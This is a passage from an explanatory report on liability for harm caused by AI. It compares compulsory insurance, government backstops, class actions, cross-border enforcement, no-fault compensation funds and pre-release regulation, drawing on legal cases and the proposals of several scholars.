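Trout warns against requiring many AI companies to carry perhaps $100 million of cover. Insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could, and the largest developers would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive would satisfy the law without anyone outside the company examining the risk.

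He would instead require only the few frontier companies to insure, each for at least $2 billion and only against named catastrophes. Policies could not exclude infrastructure failures or biological weapons. Captives and insurers with weak finances would not qualify. At the prices insurers quoted him, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year. The leading companies could afford that, but it would be a serious obstacle to a new competitor.

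Even $2 billion of cover would not change the choice of Ramakrishnan's developer through the premium alone. With its own $5 billion, the developer would have $7 billion at stake, and the $50 million regime becomes its cheapest option only at $8 billion. A policy of this size would therefore improve safety mainly if the insurer inspected the developer and made particular precautions a condition of cover.

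Since Trout expects the market to fail well below $2 billion, he suggests that the government encourage developers to form a mutual. If they refused, it could compel insurers to create a joint company like ANI. A mutual would have access to the developers' own engineers and would return any surplus to its members. It would also spread losses among competitors, as Friedman's shared residual liability does, but they would pay at least part of the cost in advance. However, companies in a race might agree to give one another lenient terms. Trout's requirement that the insurer hold a high financial rating would discourage it from charging too little, but the rating agencies would also find AI hard to assess.

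Compulsory insurance also lets insurers stop development by refusing to sell. After the attacks of 2001, insurers quickly withdrew from terrorism risks, and they could do the same after a first AI disaster. Trout considers a halt caused by missing insurance a hollow victory for safety. Someone who thinks frontier AI development is too dangerous to continue might welcome the halt, but insurers could refuse as easily because they lack capital as because they judge the danger too great. A law that makes insurance compulsory should therefore specify what happens if nobody will sell it.

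### The state as insurer of last resort

A government can cover losses that no company can, because it can borrow after the disaster and repay the debt from taxes over decades. It therefore matters much less that saving $100 billion from premiums would take a thousand years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a structure for AI modelled on Price-Anderson, the American nuclear scheme. Private insurers and the industry would bear the first losses, and the government would cover the rest. In return, the government could demand better security, more transparency and a contribution to the cost. The paper argues that this kind of government promise encourages private insurers to take on more risk, and notes that Price-Anderson has earned the American government a modest net revenue.

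That revenue does not prove that the government charged enough, because the disaster it was insuring against has not happened. An insurer of the developer with a 0.1% risk would also profit in 999 years out of 1,000.

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government charge each developer a fee based on the risk that developer creates. If a $100 billion loss had a 0.1% chance of occurring each year and private insurance covered the first $20 billion, the government's expected cost would be $80 million a year. Trout would return the fees to the industry to fund research that reduces the uninsurable risks, using a matching formula that favours projects with many contributors.

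He prefers this to Weil's punitive damages for near misses, provided that the government can price the risk accurately. It would require less litigation and make it clearer to developers what they need to fix. It also doesn't depend on a near miss occurring, and it would avoid the constitutional limits on punitive awards. But an agency would have to estimate the same tiny probabilities that Weil would leave to juries. Unlike a jury, it could employ specialists, apply one method to every developer and correct its figures each year. Trout has suggested that prediction markets might help, while accepting that they need considerable work first.

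A badly priced guarantee could be worse than none. The fund that pays for American oil spills gets most of its income from a tax on each barrel. Careful and careless companies pay the same rate, so the tax gives them no reason to prevent spills. The federal programme that has backed terrorism insurance since 2002 charges insurers nothing in advance. Developers would lobby for similar treatment, and officials who wanted to support a national industry might agree.

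Even if the government refused to offer a guarantee, it would almost certainly pay for emergency services and relief after an AI catastrophe that destroyed several hundred billion dollars of property. It might also rescue the developer if the economy depended on its models. Developers already benefit from the expectation of this help without paying for it. Charging them a fee for a guarantee would make them bear some of the cost. Even a roughly estimated fee would be an improvement if it rose with the danger and did not excuse the developer from liability.

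## Harms that a claim for damages cannot reach

Insurance and public guarantees pay only when somebody has a valid claim, and AI can do serious harm without giving anyone a claim worth bringing. Individual losses may be too small to sue over, the harm may be too diffuse to trace or occur in another country, or a catastrophe may leave no working court to hear the case. Absolute liability frees victims from having to prove carelessness, but that helps little here because these claims fail for other reasons.

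### Small losses to many people

Suppose a flaw in an AI agent that pays household bills makes it overpay by $20 in each of ten million homes. The total loss is $200 million, but just filing a case in an American federal court costs $405, so nobody will sue alone. A developer that expects this has little financial reason to spend even $1 million preventing the flaw.

A class action is meant to solve this problem. One or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the lawyers take a share of any money recovered, often a quarter to a third. The judge must first find that the representatives are suitable and that the questions the members have in common outweigh their individual ones. A case over the billing flaw would probably qualify, because the same error affected every home. If a chatbot had misled ten million people, each in a different conversation, the judge might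 well refuse, because each person would have to show what the chatbot said and that they relied on it.

Contracts can also block a class action. In *AT&T Mobility v Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over $30.22 of sales tax on phones that the company had advertised as free. The U.S. Supreme Court enforced a clause that made customers take their disputes to arbitration one at a time. OpenAI's terms for American consumers include a similar clause, though it cannot bind people who never agreed to it.

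A US federal court will hear a claim for damages only from someone who has suffered a concrete harm. In *TransUnion v Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages for the false flags, because the agency had not sent the others' reports to any third party. A developer whose model held false information about millions of people could similarly argue that those people cannot claim damages unless the model had given that information to a user.

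A more basic obstacle is that a careless person generally owes strangers nothing for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from an injury to their body or property. In *Robins Dry Dock v Flint* (1927), a dry dock had damaged a ship's propeller, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the company hiring the ship could not recover from the dock for the lost use of the ship. Ramakrishnan imagines a stock trader whose escaped parrot talks plausibly about the markets. A listener who loses money on the parrot's tips has no claim against the trader, even if the loss was foreseeable. By the same rule, the victims of an AI agent that commits fraud have no negligence claim against its developer. Judges keep the rule because a single careless statement or power cut can cost an unlimited number of people money.

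Ramakrishnan would make a limited exception. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or intentional tort, such as fraud, if a human did it. He relies partly on a 2023 case in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for supervising its employee badly, although the loss was purely financial. He argues that a developer is even more closely connected to the wrong than the bank was, because it made the agent. Many developers have also promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour.

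This exception is sensible, but it would not cover the overpaid bills, because an honest mistake is not fraud. The customers might have a contract claim against the company that sold them the agent, but probably not against a developer that only supplied the model. Absolute liability would not help them unless the statute covered purely financial losses.

Public authorities can get around several of these obstacles. A state attorney general can sue under consumer-protection law without forming a class, and an arbitration clause in a customer's contract does not bind the state. California allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. The penalties for ten million violations could in theory reach $25 billion, 125 times the loss, though a judge would surely order far less. But officials have few staff and choose their cases, and consumer law usually covers only unfair or deceptive practices,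 so a careful developer might owe nothing. A legislature that wanted to deter small losses could let the attorney general recover the victims' total loss without proving fault.

### Losses the law does not count, and losses it cannot trace

Harm can also build up with no single event and no particular injured person. AI might take over work that millions of people do for a living, or fill the internet with so much false material that people can no longer tell what is true. Tort law offers very little in either case, though for different reasons.

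Tort law does not compensate people for jobs lost to AI competition. An illustrator who loses her clients to an image generator has no tort claim, even if she can prove how much income she lost and to whose product, because losing to a competitor is not a legal wrong. English judges took this view in 1410, when two schoolmasters in Gloucester complained that a new school had driven their fees down from 40 pence a quarter to 12. If the developer copied her pictures to train its model, she may have a copyright claim, but that would compensate her for the copying, not for her lost career.

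Tort law deliberately refuses damages for jobs lost to new technology, since otherwise the inventor of any better machine would owe damages to the people it replaced. Ramakrishnan sees a case for public compensation if AI causes widespread unemployment, but he doubts that people should have to prove a tort claim to receive it, or that it should cover only harm from AI.

Claims for damages over false information fail partly because the harm is hard to trace. If a man dies because false medical posts persuaded him to stop his treatment, his death is an injury that tort law recognises. But he may have read hundreds of posts over a year, some by people and some by several different models, and his family could not show which of them changed his mind. Claims over wider damage, such as voters acting on false beliefs, fail both because no individual voter has suffered an injury that a court would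 recognise and because nobody can trace a lost election to a particular model.

Weil wants tort law at the centre of AI policy, but he accepts that it cannot handle disinformation, election interference, or harms with very indirect causes. In his hypothetical example of an indirect cause, Meta publishes a model's weights and Chinese laboratories learn enough from them to approach the frontier. OpenAI then hurries, takes less care, and releases a system that hurts people. Meta contributed to the harm, but holding it liable would not be plausible. Weil thinks this may justify regulating open releases directly.

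Economists usually propose a tax for harm that cannot be traced to its source. Weil points out that a government can tax carbon dioxide without tracing a particular flood to a particular emitter, because it can estimate the damage each ton does. He prefers liability for AI because nobody can say in advance how much risk a particular release adds, but an accident can often be traced to a particular system. Diffuse harm from AI is harder to address than carbon emissions or AI accidents, because nobody can trace it and it has no measurable unit, like a ton of carbon dioxide, to tax.

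Cooter and Porat (2005) proposed a rule for cases in which a government can measure the total harm but not each party's share. Each participant pays for all the harm above the level that is best for society. Suppose criminals use four companies' models for online fraud, and the best level is $100 million of losses a year but the actual level is $160 million. Each company pays the full $60 million difference. If one of them lets losses grow by another dollar, its bill grows by a dollar, so it has the right incentive even though nobody knows its share. If all four take proper care, they pay nothing.

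However, a careful company would pay as much as its careless rivals, and the government would collect $240 million for $60 million of excess harm. The government would also have to know the ideal total amount of harm. Officials might estimate that for fraud, but they cannot reliably measure even the actual damage to public trust.

Governments have sometimes sued over harm to the public as a whole. In 1998, 46 American states settled with the largest tobacco companies for about $206 billion over 25 years. The states could count their loss because they had paid for smokers' medical treatment. Public nuisance, a claim for interfering with a right that everyone shares, could cover harms beyond such expenses, but courts disagree about its limits. Oklahoma won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson over opioids, but the state's supreme court overturned the award in 2021 because it did not think nuisance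 law covered making and selling a lawful drug. A state suing over AI would have the best chance where it had spent its own money, for example on restoring public computer systems.

### Harm across borders

An AI agent can injure people in a country where its developer has no office, staff or money. The victims must find a court with power over the developer, establish which country's law applies, and then collect the judgment. The people of Bhopal had trouble pursuing claims against Union Carbide even though its subsidiary ran a factory in their city.

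American courts do not always have power over a foreign company whose product hurts an American. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey metalworker had lost four fingers in an English company's machine. The Supreme Court held that he could not sue the company in New Jersey, because it had sold through a distributor in Ohio and had not aimed its business at New Jersey. A foreign laboratory that posts its model's weights online for the whole world could make the same argument.

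If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive can make its importer or authorised representative liable, so victims may have someone inside the EU to sue. But there may be no importer when people download a free model directly from a foreign website.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a January 2026 paper on cross-border AI harm, gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a local court can deal with the company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Courts often apply the law of the place where the damage occurs, so the harm from an agent that attacks computers in ten countries could fall under ten sets of rules, one of which might be India's absolute liability.

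Weil warns that even claimants who win may struggle to enforce a judgment if the developer has few assets where the injuries occur, and suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 is a general treaty of this kind, but neither the United States nor China was a party to it in 2025. The convention also fits these cases badly because, for injuries outside a contract, its main rule covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment. A developer would argue that it acted where it trained and released the model.

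Weil also expects strict rules to push some AI development into countries with weaker ones. This is less of a danger with companies that want paying customers in the stricter country, because its legislature could require them to keep insurance or a deposit there to compensate victims as a condition of doing business. It could not do this to a laboratory that gives its model away from abroad. Liability is also weak against governments, which often have legal immunity and respond more to politics than to damages, so nationalising a country's leading laboratories would remove much of the threat of liability.

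*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* draws on other international schemes and suggests combining strict liability, compensation funds, a single liable party and risk-sharing between countries. It deliberately does not design an institution. One of its models is the no-fault programme for COVID-19 vaccines supplied to poorer countries through COVAX. People could claim compensation without suing a foreign manufacturer, even in conflict zones and places with weak courts.

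The paper's other main model, nuclear liability, shows how long international agreement can take. Two systems of treaties grew up in the 1960s, and nothing linked them until the late 1980s, so an accident in a country under one system created no liability for damage in a country under the other. Some governments objected to paying for other countries' bad management. For AI, the paper expects rivalry between the United States and China to make agreement harder still, and warns that high minimum insurance could exclude poorer countries. Time limits would also be a problem, because some harm from AI may build up slowly without anyone noticing when it began. The nuclear rules generally allow ten years for property claims and, in many countries, thirty for personal injury.

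A worldwide fund is therefore unlikely soon. A few allied countries could more easily agree to enforce one another's court judgments against AI developers, but that would leave out the foreign developers who are hardest to reach.

### When nobody is left to sue

A claim for damages requires a court, a defendant and someone to receive the money. A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the defendant, and a larger one might destroy the courts or kill the claimants. Relatives can sue over a death only if they survive, and nobody can sue on behalf of people who will never be born. Incentives to prevent such a catastrophe therefore have to work before it happens.

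The prospect of liability may even make a developer more reckless, which Ramakrishnan explains using what economists call gambling for resurrection. Suppose a developer with $5 billion of assets has caused an accident and expects a court to order it to pay $8 billion in two years' time. A rushed release has a 20% chance of earning $10 billion, which could save the company, and a 1% chance of killing thousands of people. Because the owners already expect to lose everything, they are no worse off if the release fails. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule may weaken this temptation, because the developer might win the first case, and further recklessness could turn the jury against it. But he expects any form of liability to have this effect to some extent.

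Weil concedes that his punitive damages for near misses fail if smaller warning accidents are unlikely. A fee based on expected harm, like the one Trout proposes, becomes unworkable for the most extreme harms. At $10 million per death, the loss of eight billion people would be an $80 quadrillion harm. A one-in-a-million chance of that would require a fee of $80 billion, and a one-in-a-billion chance would require $80 million. Nobody can tell which of these probabilities is closer to the truth for a new AI model, yet the first fee would stop almost any release and the second would barely affect the largest developers.

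A licensing official would be just as uncertain, but would not have to put a price on the risk and could demand particular tests, stronger security or a delay before allowing the release.

### Choosing between liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) sets out four criteria for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the danger, whether the company could pay for the harm, how likely the company is to escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. Liability works best when companies know more than regulators, can pay, and expect victims to sue. It also saves money when accidents are rare, because courts act only after one happens, while a regulator has to check every company.

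Applied to the four kinds of harm, the criteria favour different tools:

| Harm | Who knows more | Ability to pay | Chance of escaping suit | Cost of running the system | Most suitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses to many people | Developer | Usually good | High if victims sue alone | High per claim, low for one joint suit | Liability, through class actions or public authorities |
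| Gradual or collective harm | Often nobody | Unclear | Very high | Very high in court | Public spending, taxes and rules on specific conduct |
| Harm across borders | Developer | Often good, but the assets are abroad | High | High | Liability backed by local insurance or deposits |
| Unsurvivable catastrophe | Developer, but incompletely | None | Certain | Moderate, since few companies need checking | Regulation before release |

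Shavell thought that societies broadly follow this logic, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulating serious dangers to health and the environment directly. He concluded in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both is generally best, because each can make up for part of the other's weakness. Regulators lack the information to set perfect rules, and liability deters imperfectly because some companies escape suit or cannot pay.

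Weil argues for putting tort law at the centre mainly because of what regulators don't know. Officials understand frontier AI less well than the laboratories do, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. They also have to judge the risk before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury can learn from the way a particular system failed. Rules can make companies adopt known precautions but are poor at making them look for new ones. He would have legislatures announce strict liability in advance and require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that a developer that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough capital could not deploy its system. He would use other policy tools where liability falls short.

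Ramakrishnan now argues that regulation before release is urgently needed. His support was weaker in 2024, when he and two colleagues wrote in *Lawfare* that they would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. Later that year he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He says they are now emerging.

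Ramakrishnan's central argument also concerns knowledge. Shavell's first criterion is who has the better information, but for some of the worst risks of frontier AI, that information does not exist yet. The threat of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for it, so Ramakrishnan wants regulation to require them to look.

He considers whether tougher liability could achieve the same result. Legislatures could make directors personally liable for a catastrophe if their company had never hired independent evaluators or had neglected a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the disaster. Personal liability would frighten managers who have little to fear from their company's bankruptcy. But he doubts that such changes would fully remove the incentive to avoid finding out about risks.

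Ramakrishnan has the better argument on unsurvivable harm, because Weil's system depends on either a warning accident or an insurer willing to cover nearly the full risk. Weil's objection to detailed technical rules is still a good one. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that Japan's nuclear oversight before the Fukushima disaster allowed people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" while following formal procedures. A duty to investigate and disclose avoids some of this difficulty, because officials can require a company to look for dangers without knowing the right precautions. Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Weil accepts that frontier models may need security rules and government help against foreign hackers.

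### What a no-fault fund could add

A no-fault fund pays victims even if nobody was careless. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) treats such funds as the "net" among three policies for harm caused by AI agents. The stick is ordinary tort liability, and the carrot is immunity for developers that accept audits and disclose information.

America's Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which began in 1988, is a working example. Manufacturers pay into a fund through a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, or $2.25 for a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot. An injured person files a claim against the government, and a specialist judge decides it without a jury. An official table lists known injuries for each vaccine and how soon they appear. If the claimant's injury matches the table, the judge presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government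 shows another cause. The fund pays medical costs and lost earnings. It also pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering or for a death, limits that Congress set in 1986.

By early 2025 the programme had paid out more than $5 billion, including lawyers' fees. It had compensated about 12,000 claimants, with awards averaging roughly $400,000, and had dismissed slightly more claims than it paid. Claims could fail even though claimants did not have to prove fault, because those whose injuries were not in the table still had to prove causation. A separate federal programme for COVID-19 vaccines, which requires stronger evidence, had paid fewer than 1% of claimants by the end of 2024.

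A similar fund for AI could help people with serious individual injuries, especially if the developer is bankrupt or abroad. A levy of 75 cents a year on each of a billion users would raise $750 million, enough for nearly 1,900 awards of $400,000. The fund would be nearly useless after a catastrophe. For a $20 loss, the paperwork would cost more than the payment. The table would also be hard to write. Doctors can compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people and watch for a known reaction, whereas an AI model can hurt people in countless ways and may change within months.

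*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* finds considerable academic support for no-fault payments but much less for making taxpayers fund them. Vaccines protect the whole public, but private companies build most AI for profit, so public funding could make society pay for the harm while the companies keep the profits. A flat levy on developers would avoid that problem, but it would charge careful and careless companies alike.

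An AI fund could preserve the developer's incentive to be careful by paying victims and then taking over their claims against the developer. It could combine thousands of similar claims into one lawsuit and afford experts that a single family could not. But even under absolute liability, the fund would have to prove causation.
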